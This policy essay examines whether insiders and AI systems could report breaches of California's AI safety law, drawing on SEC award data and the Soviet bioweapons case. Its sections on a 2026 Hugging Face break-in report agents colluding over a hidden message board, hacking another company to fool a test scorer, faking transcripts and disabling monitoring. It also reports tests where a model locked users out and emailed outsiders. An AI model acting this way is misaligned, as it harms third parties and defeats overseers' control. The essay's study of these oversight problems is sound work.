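If the SEC uses a whistleblower's tip and wins a large enough case, she can apply for an award, and the agency decides whether her information contributed. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency normally starts from the full 30% if the award is unlikely to exceed $5 million and nothing counts against her. In larger cases, it considers how important her information was and how much she helped. It can pay less if she waited too long to report or took part in the misconduct. In fiscal 2025, it reduced eight awards for delay and four for involvement.

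The SEC pays whistleblowers from a fund of sanctions collected from companies and people who break securities law. A whistleblower receives no payment unless the SEC collects money. In 2025, one whistleblower who had saved investigators a lot of time in a complicated case went unpaid because the SEC had not yet collected any.

WNN's *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* (2026) puts total SEC whistleblower awards at $600 million in fiscal 2023, $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) counted 47 recipients and the next report counted 48, so the average award fell from about $5.4 million to $1.25 million. The SEC paid out $170 million in fiscal 2025, but much of that apparently went to people who had won their awards earlier.

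Debevoise suggests that closer scrutiny of claims may explain part of the fall, and notes that the current administration has also reduced enforcement overall. Whatever the cause, an employee deciding whether to risk her job can't know how generous the agency will be by the time her case ends. An AI programme could reduce this uncertainty by fixing the percentage in law, although the penalty would still depend on how willing the government was to pursue the company.

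The SEC also received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, of which two people sent roughly 12,000. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that the whistleblower office has only 30 to 50 staff. Even without those two people's tips, each staff member would have 300 to 500 to read a year. An AI whistleblower office would probably hear from far fewer insiders. If one in every hundred of the 5,000 technical staff at the top companies sent a tip each year, the office would receive 50. The difficulty would be finding those 50 among the tips from the public and hiring people who could understand them.

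### Does paying people work?

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, recommends rewarding whistleblowers at labs as well as protecting them, partly because they could lose their equity by reporting. According to Beri and Baker, the best reward in Yehonatan Givati's economic models rises with how much the whistleblower stands to lose and how much the company gains by breaking the law. Both amounts could be very large in AI.

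Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review by Niklas Wallmeier, which found that people in experiments are more likely to report wrongdoing when they can earn money by doing so. But these participants risk little, and a modest payment that changes their behaviour may have no effect on a lab employee who might give up a career by reporting.

A 2010 study by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, also described by Beri and Baker, provides evidence on the other side. It examined 26 people who had reported fraud by drug companies under the False Claims Act, which entitles successful whistleblowers to a share of the money the government recovers. Although they could earn a great deal, the whistleblowers gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. If those were their real motives, many might have come forward without the prospect of a reward.

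The study doesn't establish that, however. People who stand to receive a large reward have an obvious reason to emphasise their better motives, and the study didn't compare them with people who couldn't earn one. Half of the participants reported stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks and insomnia. Someone may report for moral reasons and still need money to cope with the consequences.

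Another objection is that payment could make employees who see reporting as a duty less willing to come forward, if their colleagues would assume they were doing it for the money. Economists call this crowding out. Wallmeier found conflicting experimental evidence on whether it happens, so a lab whose staff care strongly about safety might gain less from rewards than a bank would.

Beri and Baker's cases show that people do report without rewards, but reveal little about how many more would report if rewards were offered. Financial motives played a part in 27% of the cases, and Markopolos was the only person who might have acted purely for money. But only four of the 30 people reported through a legal process that could have paid them.

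The SEC's record is disputed in the same way. Beri and Baker point out that its whistleblower programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. But Schneier on Security's *The SEC Whistleblower Program Is Dominating Regulatory Enforcement* argues that the programme hasn't increased the number of enforcement actions, has overwhelmed the agency with tips it can't easily use, and has turned the search for corporate wrongdoing into a business. Both could be right, since the SEC might be bringing the same number of cases with better evidence. Nobody knows how much of the $4 billion it would have recovered without paying for tips.

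A large number of false reports may be less of a problem than it seems, because false reports harm companies mainly when they lead to penalties. If a regulator punished innocent labs almost as often as guilty ones, a lab would gain little by following the rules. A careful office that rejected thousands of bad tips would not create that problem, though it would need enough staff to review them.

Beri and Baker also think some people should perhaps not qualify for the same rewards, such as auditors, who already have good reasons to look for wrongdoing. A similar exception might apply to the embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI, whose independence would be easier to question if they could earn millions by finding a breach.

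### A reward compared with a lab employee's equity

If California paid whistleblowers under SB 53 on the SEC's terms, the engineer in the earlier example would get nothing for reporting the approval script, even if the state won the maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation. The SEC pays whistleblowers only when sanctions exceed $1 million.

If California dropped that threshold, she would receive between $100,000 and $300,000. Going by self-reported figures that Ganz and Koch cite, a typical Anthropic engineer earns about $245,000 to $317,000 a year in equity, so even the largest award would equal roughly one year's equity. Someone with $2 million at stake, about what Kokotajlo risked when he left OpenAI, would recover at most 15% of it.

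Higher penalties would change the result more than a higher percentage would.

| Penalty | Award at 10% | Award at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million, the maximum per violation under SB 53 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| $10 million, the maximum in an earlier draft of SB 53 | $1 million | $3 million |
| $50 million, or 1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $5 billion | $5 million | $15 million |

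Suppose the engineer thinks her report has a 50% chance of leading to the $1 million penalty, and a 25% chance of getting her fired and losing her $2 million in equity. At the 30% rate, her expected award is $150,000 and her expected loss is $500,000. The penalty would have to be about $3.3 million for her expected award to equal her expected loss. Damages from a successful retaliation lawsuit would improve her position, but she might wait years for them.

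Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers more than 30% of the penalty, unless penalties are large enough for 30% to make up for the careers they may give up. But the reward has to stay below the penalty, or an employee and her company could break the law together, pay the fine, collect the larger reward and split the difference. So even if an engineer who stood to lose about $2 million received almost all of a $1 million penalty, she would recover only about half of her loss.

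A court might count each of the 400 unapproved experiments as a separate violation instead of treating the script as one. The maximum penalty would then be $400 million, and a 30% award could reach $120 million. An employee could hardly rely on that before she reported, since the state might never seek such a penalty.

Enforcing some rules may bring in no money to share with whistleblowers. The most valuable result of reporting a forbidden project, for example, could be an order to stop it. To reward such a report, lawmakers would need to pay a fixed sum or find another way to value it. Guaranteeing compensation for lost equity might do more for most employees, and it would help even when the company paid no penalty.

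### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Most whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample reported on organisations that the public already knew about. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a closer match for a covert research project. The Soviet Union secretly expanded the programme despite having signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975 and banned countries from developing or producing such weapons.

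Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of secret laboratories disguised as a commercial organisation. It employed several thousand scientists and technicians, according to *Vladimir Pasechnik*, Wright's (2001) obituary in the Guardian. They worked on diseases such as plague and anthrax, which are also studied in legitimate medical research.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the main institutes of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons agency, defected to Britain in October 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, he revealed that the Soviet programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. Kanatjan Alibekov, now known as Ken Alibek, defected in 1992 after 17 years at Biopreparat. In *Biohazard*, he writes that he gave American officials their "first comprehensive picture" of the agency's activities.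 According to Chas (2022), the full extent of the programme emerged only after the two men defected.

Pasechnik defected more than 14 years after the treaty took effect. Zilinskas writes that a British newspaper first identified him in 1994, and that many people outside the security services only then learned of the programme. The treaty had by then been in force for about 19 years.

The case supports Scher's ranking of whistleblowers above intelligence gathering for finding covert projects. Foreign governments had satellites and spies but badly underestimated the programme until an insider described it. The case is weaker evidence against inspectors, because the treaty had not created an inspection system. Pasechnik's information helped bring about inspections. CounterVortex's *Biopreparat* recounts that the British and American leaders, Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush, responded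 by pressing Mikhail Gorbachev to open the Soviet sites.

Biopreparat also weakens Baker and colleagues' argument that large groups struggle to keep secrets. Thousands of people worked there, yet 14 years passed before any of them is known to have given Western governments a detailed account. Not all of them would have understood the whole programme, and even managers lacked access to the most important military decisions. Pasechnik and Alibek could reveal so much partly because they were senior.

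Soviet scientists faced much greater obstacles to reporting than most AI researchers do. Their own government was breaking the rule, and they had to leave the country to report it safely, whereas an engineer in San Francisco can call the Attorney General from home. Researchers on a secret AI project run by a state would be in a position closer to that of the Soviet scientists.

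## Would enough people inside see a breach?

Thousands of people worked on the Soviet biological weapons programme, but few of them could have described it to an investigator. Similarly, few of the people involved in a breach at an AI lab might be useful witnesses, even if many took part. An insider can report a breach only if she has seen the activity, knows the rule and has grounds to think the activity breaks it. The engineer who wrote the script that approved 400 experiments would meet all three conditions, but most of her colleagues wouldn't.

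### What a witness needs

The number of people who see a breach depends on the kind of breach. Baker and colleagues list who would know about different violations. If a company secretly builds a data centre, the possible witnesses include construction workers, security guards, suppliers and finance staff. If it runs a forbidden project on chips that the authorities already know about, the witnesses are mainly the researchers, the managers who ordered the work and the staff who run the computers. If it only lies about a project it has declared, even the staff who run the computers may notice nothing. Most breaches of a rule on internal research would happen on known chips, so they would have relatively few witnesses.

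A company can further reduce the number of people who would see a breach by restricting who may know about a project, and it may have good security reasons to do so. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI said it was tightening control over access to its model weights. An engineer on a neighbouring team may know that a restricted project exists without knowing what it does.

Approval procedures can increase the number of people who would see a breach. A specialist in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that changing a chip's design normally requires several layers of sign-off, so many people at the manufacturer would know about it. A law could likewise create witnesses by requiring several teams to approve a risky training run.

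If a rule is vague, insiders may see the activity and not recognize it as a breach. A researcher can easily tell whether a person approved an experiment, but may find it much harder to tell whether her new training method is "forbidden research", particularly if that depends on how well the method works in a larger model that nobody has trained yet.

Some dangers become clear only after an incident. When OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it re-examined a training run that had contributed to the model mainly responsible. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how agents in that run increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and how the training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI found the pattern with monitoring it had improved using lessons from the incident. An employee who looked at the same run in June might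 have seen only agents cheating on their tasks, which is a common problem.

### Who noticed the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in grew out of a difficult hacking test that OpenAI gave to tens of thousands of agents. Of the roughly 1,200 that found a way to exchange messages, about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test, so they could fool the scorer.

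OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before the attack. The entry for 27 June comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises the company's technical report. The other entries come from OpenAI's own account.

| Date (2026) | Who noticed what | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July response did not learn of the board or grasp its significance |
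| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using a message board | On-call staff decided not to stop the test |
| 5 July | The security team opened an incident after agents' activity had caused an outage | The team closed a security hole and rebuilt the affected service, which also wiped the board, and testing resumed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI had not yet connected the intrusion to its agents |
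| 19 July | A monitoring alert flagged unusual use of credentials at OpenAI | Staff investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI's investigators linked the activity to Hugging Face | OpenAI notified Hugging Face and announced its involvement on 21 July |

OpenAI also acknowledged in July that Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion on its own. OpenAI says its own investigation made the connection, but California's complaint states that the company claimed to have learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

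Several groups at OpenAI had each seen part of the problem before the attack. The team that noticed the message board in May had no obvious breach to report, because an agent leaving a note for another agent was strange but harmless. If the law had required labs to stop any test in which agents got unauthorised internet access, that team would have had a clear violation to report about six weeks before the attack. The on-call staff in June would also have had one, but they would have been reporting their own decision to continue.

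Outsiders know much less about how OpenAI's staff responded than about what the agents did. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the agents' behaviour from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and its own investigation, so the evidence about who noticed the warning signs comes mostly from OpenAI itself, which missed them.

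### The chance of at least one report

Suppose *n* people know about a breach and each independently reports it with probability *p*. The probability that everyone stays silent is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| People who know | Each has a 0.1% chance of reporting | Each has a 1% chance | Each has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
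| 50 | 5% | 39% | Over 99% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% | Almost 100% |

If 200 people know about a breach, a report is likely even though each of them will almost certainly keep quiet. If only ten know, each would need an 18% chance of reporting for a report to be equally likely. A manager who wants to hide a breach can therefore make a report much less likely by keeping the group small.

The number of people who know of a breach, *n*, can be much smaller than the number who work on the project. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Baker and colleagues count 85 of them as "core contributors". If each person who knew of a breach had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94% if all 287 knew and 57% if only the core group did. But if a team leader and two engineers skipped a required check, only those three might know, and the chance would fall to 3%.

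Nobody has measured *p* at an AI lab, and the fraud surveys and famous cases discussed earlier don't supply it either.

### People don't decide independently

Colleagues at a lab share an employer, a culture and often a financial interest in the company's success, so their decisions about whether to report a breach are likely to be correlated. If 200 people at each of ten labs knew of a breach there, and each person independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that a given breach would be reported would be about 87%. If instead loyalty or fear kept everyone silent at nine of the labs, and each person at the tenth had a 10% chance of reporting, the average would still be 1%, but the chance that a given breach would be reported would fall to about 10%, because only the tenth lab would be likely to produce a report.

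In general, for a given average willingness to report, the chance that anyone comes forward falls as people's decisions depend more on something they share.

Pay is one such influence. When staff hold equity in the company, a report that damages it also costs the reporter's friends money. Managers can also change everyone's willingness to report at once by how they treat one person. OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three researchers in the autumn, for example, may have made their former colleagues more cautious about talking to outsiders.

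People in a larger group may be less likely to report a breach, since each can assume that somebody else will. If being one of 200 people who shared the secret cut each person's chance of reporting it from 1% to 0.05%, the chance that at least one of them would report it would be about 10%, roughly the same as with ten people at 1% each.

A colleague's example can also encourage people to speak, though it can't help the first person to do so. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, and intended to explain his decision at some point. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he writes that Jacob Coxon's resignation that week made him want to say more right away. But Benton was giving a general warning about AI companies, which is easier than accusing an employer of a breach.

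Baker and colleagues propose regular interviews, which would reduce the dependence on employees coming forward on their own. An employee who would never start a complaint might still answer a direct question truthfully, or contradict a colleague's account. People who wanted to hide a breach would all have to lie convincingly instead of just keeping quiet.

### Fewer people and more agents

Automation reduces *n*. If AI agents took over the work of 190 people on a 200-person project, the chance of a report in the simple model would fall from 87% to 10%. The remaining people might also be less likely to report a breach. Baker and colleagues expect some humans to stay on as leaders, as overseers of AI systems and as data centre staff. The leaders may have ordered the breach, and a technician who replaces broken chips knows little about what the chips are computing.

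Chan and colleagues add that people who do less of the research could lose both the opportunity to see a problem and the expertise to recognise it. They estimate that once AI systems match experts at AI research, at running costs similar to today's, one leading company's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands of people, so even if none lost their jobs, each would see a tiny fraction of the work.

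The Hugging Face break-in was an early example. No employee took part in the attack, so people could learn of it only by noticing an alert or reading the agents' records.

But agents also leave far better records than people do. METR's team could read the reasoning that agents wrote down before they acted, which no investigator of a human conspiracy can do. Scher argues that closely monitoring AI systems also raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But he warns that AI researchers are trivially easy to copy and harder to detect than human ones, especially if they can run on consumer hardware.

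An automated lab may therefore have plenty of evidence of a breach even if few people witness it. Somebody still has to read that evidence, and the agents may have altered it. In about 7% of the transcripts METR studied, agents had faked part of the record of what they did, though the examples it found were small and obvious tests. The transcripts were so long that METR had to use other AI agents to analyse them, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits.

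### Could AI systems report breaches?

If agents replace the people who would have known about a breach, the agents could perhaps report it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI engineering agents to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A company could remove this behaviour or never train it, but the people responsible could themselves become whistleblowers.

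AI companies have so far been reluctant to let their models contact outsiders. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to tell the people it works for about rogue behaviour by any AI, including itself. But for now Anthropic wants Claude to almost entirely rule out reporting human misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, because it doesn't think the model's judgement is good enough. The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, listed whistleblowing among the goals that models should not pursue on their own initiative.

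Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, had gone further than that in the company's tests. When testers gave it evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, access to a computer's command line and an instruction to take initiative, it frequently locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and law enforcement. Anthropic warned that this could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information.

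METR found no case in which an agent in the Hugging Face break-in tried to alert a human, and only three to six transcripts in which one considered it. Yet many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

If each of the 1,200 agents had had an independent 1% chance of alerting someone, the odds that none would do so would have been about one in 170,000. Their chances were clearly not independent, since about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. If the copies share the same reluctance to report, a thousand of them may be little more likely to alert someone than one. A developer could get more independent reports by having a different model, perhaps from another company, watch the agents.

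Some of the agents' reasons for keeping quiet would be fairly easy to address. In the few cases METR found, agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, saw no easy way to reach a human, or took their concern to the other agents instead. A developer could give every agent a reporting channel and instructions on when to use it. That might not be enough for agents that are strongly motivated to complete an impossible task.

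False alarms are a harder problem. METR used an AI classifier to search for transcripts in which agents considered alerting humans, and at least four of the ten it flagged were mistakes. Investigators can easily check ten transcripts, but Anthropic screened over a billion agent actions in August 2026. If a reporting system wrongly flagged one in a million of those actions, officials would receive about 1,000 false reports a month from one company.

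Officials would also need a reason to take an absence of reports as a sign that no breach had occurred. METR used AI analysts to study agents, and Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that one researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation". METR found that the analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One analyst reported that an agent had attached a harmless-sounding explanation to malicious code, but didn't make clear that the explanation was deceptive. METR noticed no outright lies by its analysts but wasn't confident that it would have.

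An AI system's report would therefore be most useful as a lead that a person could check, such as the name of a log and the time of a suspicious entry. Under the companies' current rules, that person would normally work for the developer. If the developer was breaking the law, a regulator might never hear about the report unless the law required the developer to pass it on.

### Should safety-minded staff stay as witnesses?

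On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, published a letter to researchers at the leading companies. In its title, he told those who prioritise safety to leave. Bengio (2026) admits that he played down colleagues' warnings for a long time. He calls this motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could continue work he loved.

His experience is relevant to whether people would report. A researcher may join a lab intending to speak up about anything dangerous, then gradually persuade herself that each new risk is acceptable. She would still see what was happening, but would no longer recognise it as a breach or feel that she should report it. If this is common, keeping safety-minded people inside labs would produce fewer reports than their original intentions suggest.

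The argument for staff who worry about safety to stay at a lab is that an outside authority can't replace them as witnesses. Suppose 200 people know about a breach. Five of them are deeply worried about safety and each have a 20% chance of reporting it, while the other 195 each have a 0.1% chance. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is 73%. If the five resign before the breach, it falls to 18%.

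Insiders also help outside investigators who already know that something has gone wrong. METR interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and relied on the company's staff to explain and assemble the data. With fewer such people at the company, METR might have found it harder to know what to ask for.

Someone who leaves can still report what she has seen, and may feel freer to do so, but she can't report breaches that happen after she leaves, and her knowledge of a fast-moving lab will soon be out of date. However, her departure may slow the company's research or, like Coxon's, draw public attention to it. Bengio's advice could therefore reduce risk overall even if it made breaches harder to detect.

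How much an employee helps enforcement by staying at a lab depends on what her job lets her see and whether she would report a violation. An employee who has access to a restricted project and would report a violation is very hard to replace. One without that access, or who has already kept quiet about a clear breach, adds little as a witness by staying. Benton took a middle course between staying and leaving by moving to METR, which has staff inside Anthropic.

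## Would a report lead to action in time?

The engineer who wrote the approval script might report it in the first week, while agents are still starting experiments that nobody has read. A report that early could stop a breach as well as expose one. But the agents would keep working while an official read the report, decided that it deserved attention, checked it against other evidence and obtained the company's records. The state could press the company to stop, or ask a court to make it stop, only after those steps.

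### What California's two offices can do

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes the Attorney General responsible for enforcing it and the Office of Emergency Services responsible for collecting companies' reports. The Attorney General can also use older laws.

| | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services |
|---|---|---|
| What arrives | Whistleblowers' reports, including hotline calls | Companies' incident reports and summaries of internal risk, and incident reports from the public |
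| Duty to respond | Must refer hotline calls to the appropriate authority | Must review companies' incident reports, but may ignore the public's |
| Power to demand records | Yes, by subpoena | None in SB 53 |
| Power to punish a breach | Can sue for a penalty | None in SB 53 |
| Power to stop research | Can ask a court for an order | None in SB 53 |

An engineer who wants to report a script that skips approvals should go to the California Attorney General, because only he can sue for SB 53's civil penalties. The California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) also takes submissions through an online portal. The portal's web page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, lists only critical safety incidents and companies' periodic risk summaries, and the script fits neither category.

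In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a study of how California is carrying out SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the state's approach as trusting companies to manage their own risks while empowering government bodies to check what they say. The law itself gives those bodies little power to do so. It doesn't let officials enter a lab, run their own tests or demand the full assessment behind a company's summary. The Attorney General can subpoena records under other laws, but he needs a reason to start an investigation, and an insider's report may be the only one he gets.

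### Who would read the report

The Office of Emergency Services is large, but it mostly deals with emergencies unrelated to AI. The Governor's budget for 2026–27 gave it $3 billion and 1,914 positions, according to the California Senate Budget Committee. Its nine divisions include disaster recovery, public safety communications and the Seismic Safety Commission, and none is devoted to AI. The office also oversees the state's cybersecurity centre, whose staff should be able to understand a report that AI agents broke into another company, but would probably need help to judge whether a new training method was dangerous.

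The Attorney General's staff are mainly lawyers and investigators. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have cost the Department of Justice, which he runs, a few million dollars a year. A separate bill, SB 69, would have the department build a team with AI expertise. The department said it would need 28 staff and outside consultants, at $7 million a year, according to the California Legislature. A full regulator would cost more. A proposed ballot measure would create a state commission for frontier AI companies, which the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly covered by fees and penalties paid by the companies.

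The state may have more trouble hiring experts than finding money. Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie study, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, but another of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. The state is recruiting from the same small group of experts as the companies it oversees, and the companies can pay far more.

More than a year after the Governor signed the law, Ziosi still treats how to sort incident reports as a choice California has to make. A sensible system would prioritize reports where the activity is still going on or the evidence could disappear, since delay makes both problems worse. The engineer's report meets both criteria and would be handled first, while a complaint about a meeting last spring could wait.

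### A danger that breaks no law

The safety researcher from the earlier example, whose tests show that the newest agents can switch off their monitoring, would have a harder time getting anyone to act. SB 53 protects her if she reasonably believes the agents pose a catastrophic risk. But if the company has kept every promise in its framework, the Attorney General has no breach of SB 53 to take to court.

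LawAI identifies this as a gap in the law. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in when a company has broken no law, the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The company doesn't have to tell the state about such a danger until it becomes a critical safety incident. The Attorney General could pass the researcher's warning to the Governor, the Legislature or the federal government. That might eventually lead to a new law, but it wouldn't stop the company from giving the agents access to outside networks next week.

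Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said even the Hugging Face break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI may offer a way round the problem. It argues that the company's conduct is a public nuisance because it could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the court accepts that creating such a risk is enough, the Attorney General could act on some warnings that allege no breach of an AI law. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has found. That objection may be fair, but it also suggests that the same argument could reach other labs. Until a court rules, an official who receives the researcher's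 warning can't be sure he has the power to act on it.

### What would confirm a breach

Some breaches are easy to check. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had accused OpenAI of a breach in February, accused it again, this time of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised for its latest models, including for loss of control, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. An official can check a website for a missing document. Whether its absence breaks the law then depends mostly on what the company promised.

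A breach inside the company's software takes more work to investigate. The engineer can name the log that shows 400 instant approvals, but she wrote the script that produced them. The company might say that she acted alone, or that she altered the log to damage her team leader. An investigator would compare the log with records that neither she nor the team leader could edit, such as a nightly backup or the records of the system that assigns jobs to chips. If the times match, the log is probably genuine. Messages between the two could then show who asked for the script.

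The investigator would also need the safety framework that applied that week and the exact version of the code. With the code, an expert could run the script on a separate computer and confirm that it approves everything. If the company has since replaced the approval system, the script may no longer run, or may behave differently. Agents now write most of the code at the leading labs, so the software could change a lot between a report and a subpoena.

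Records can disappear without any intent to hide them. When OpenAI's security team rebuilt a service on 5 July after an outage, it also wiped the message board the agents had been using. Agents can destroy evidence too. Those in the Hugging Face attack tried to tamper with their own transcripts. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. A gap in a log might therefore mean that nothing happened, that a person deleted something or that an agent did.

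SB 53 does little to prevent this. If a company removes information from a document it has to publish, it must keep the full version for five years, but the Act contains no general duty to keep logs, code or agents' transcripts. Under ordinary American court rules, a company must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, but a company that doesn't know about the engineer's report may have no reason to expect one. A letter ordering it to keep the approval log would give it a reason. But the team leader would then also know that one of the few people aware of the script had talked.

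A law could avoid this dilemma by making every large lab keep such records for a fixed period, whether or not anyone had complained. Each lab could also send the state a cryptographic hash of its logs every day. The hash would reveal no trade secrets, and if the state later obtained the logs, it could check that nobody had changed them since the lab sent the hash. The state couldn't tell from the hash whether the logs were accurate to begin with, so the lab would still need to stop agents from writing false entries.

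### How quickly the state moved in 2026

The Hugging Face case gives some idea of how long this takes. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. California Attorney General Bonta's office opened a formal investigation into the incident and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta sued on 16 November, 118 days after the announcement.

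That was fast for corporate litigation. The state also had an unusually easy case, because the company had admitted the central facts and the whole industry was watching. An investigation that began with an anonymous report about an unknown project would have neither advantage. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material, while OpenAI told Boone that it has engaged constructively with his office and published detailed technical and independent reports.

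The attack lasted about two and a half days, Xinhua reports, so no lawsuit could have stopped it. OpenAI tightened its controls over the summer and had released new models by mid-September, two months before the state went to court. A judge can order a temporary halt before a trial, but the Attorney General would need persuasive evidence to get one, and collecting that evidence was the slowest step.

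### Delays and the pace of research

SB 53 gives a company 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both periods begin only when the company discovers the incident, so a lab with poor monitoring gets more time. The company must also update its directors and officers on anonymous internal reports at least once a quarter. If the safety researcher reported anonymously the day after an update, the board might not learn of her warning for three months.

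Wrongdoing in other industries has often gone on for years. Beri and Baker's *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* includes 19 cases of continuous wrongdoing with a known end date, which lasted a median of three years and an average of about seven. Slow reporting was probably only part of the delay, since most whistleblowers in the full sample reported within a year of discovering the problem. These durations also include any time before the whistleblower noticed the problem and any time the organisation or the authorities took to respond.

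Such delays would matter much more if AI research sped up. Chan and colleagues use a simple model to estimate a tenfold speed-up within about a year and a half of full automation. In the model, the growth rate of software quality, *A*, is proportional to *A*^(λ − β), where λ measures how much additional research labour speeds up progress and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Averages from three fields of AI research give λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so the exponent is 0.39.

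With those values, each doubling of software quality makes progress about 1.31 times faster, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. The first takes 4.5 months, roughly the time in which better software now halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. The pace takes more than nine months to double and then increases fivefold in the next seven or eight, so an agency that was keeping up in the first year could fall far behind before its next budget.

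The table converts the delays into progress at today's pace.

| Delay | Length | Equivalent at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting an incident that poses an imminent danger | 24 hours | 10 days |
| Reporting any other critical safety incident | 15 days | 5 months |
| Longest wait for a quarterly update to the board | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| From OpenAI's announcement to California's lawsuit | 118 days | Just over 3 years |
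| Median length of wrongdoing in Beri and Baker's cases | 3 years | 30 years, if such a pace could last |

At ten times today's pace, the computing power needed to train a given model would halve every two weeks and fall about a hundredfold in a quarter. A forbidden training run that needed 1,000 chips when somebody reported it might need only ten by the time the board heard about it three months later. An order to shut down the original cluster would then achieve little if anyone involved still had the method. A court could also order the company to delete the model, but researchers could still remember an algorithm a few lines long.

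This calculation depends on assumptions that may well be wrong. AI doesn't yet do all the research at any lab. The estimates of *r*, which is λ divided by β, are also very uncertain. In two of the three fields, the 90% ranges (0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71) include values below 1, at which progress would fade. Only the third range, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1. Chan and colleagues add that the historical data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains they credit to better software may have come from more chips. They also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make the true value higher. A shortage of chips for experiments might slow progress, and so might training runs, which can take three months or more.

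Even a much smaller acceleration would make enforcement harder. At twice today's pace, the 118 days between OpenAI's announcement and the lawsuit would be enough time for progress that now takes nearly eight months.

Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare their responses in advance. They suggest, among other things, agreeing with data centre operators and AI companies on ways to pause specific research workloads. After a credible report that agents were running without approval, a government could then have those jobs suspended for a few days while an inspector read the log. The rest of the lab would carry on. A false report would cause the company some delay, so the law would need a time limit and a quick appeal. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government might misuse badly designed controls to slow down every company except a favoured one.

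### Deterrence when enforcement is slow

A report may be useful even if the state acts too late to stop the breach. A team leader who expects one of her engineers to call the Attorney General may never ask for the script that would break the rules. Speed matters less on this view, because people are deterred by the punishment they expect. Tax evaders, for instance, may fear an audit that is years away.

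A company that weighs only money will be deterred from a breach if the expected penalty exceeds what the breach brings in. The expected penalty is the chance that somebody reports the breach, times the chance that the state then proves it, times the size of the penalty. If 200 people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 87% in the simple model used earlier. If the state proves half of the cases reported to it, the chance of punishment is 43%, and the penalty would have to exceed $23 million to deter a breach worth $10 million. If only ten people know, the chance of punishment falls to about 5% and the necessary penalty rises to roughly $200 million.

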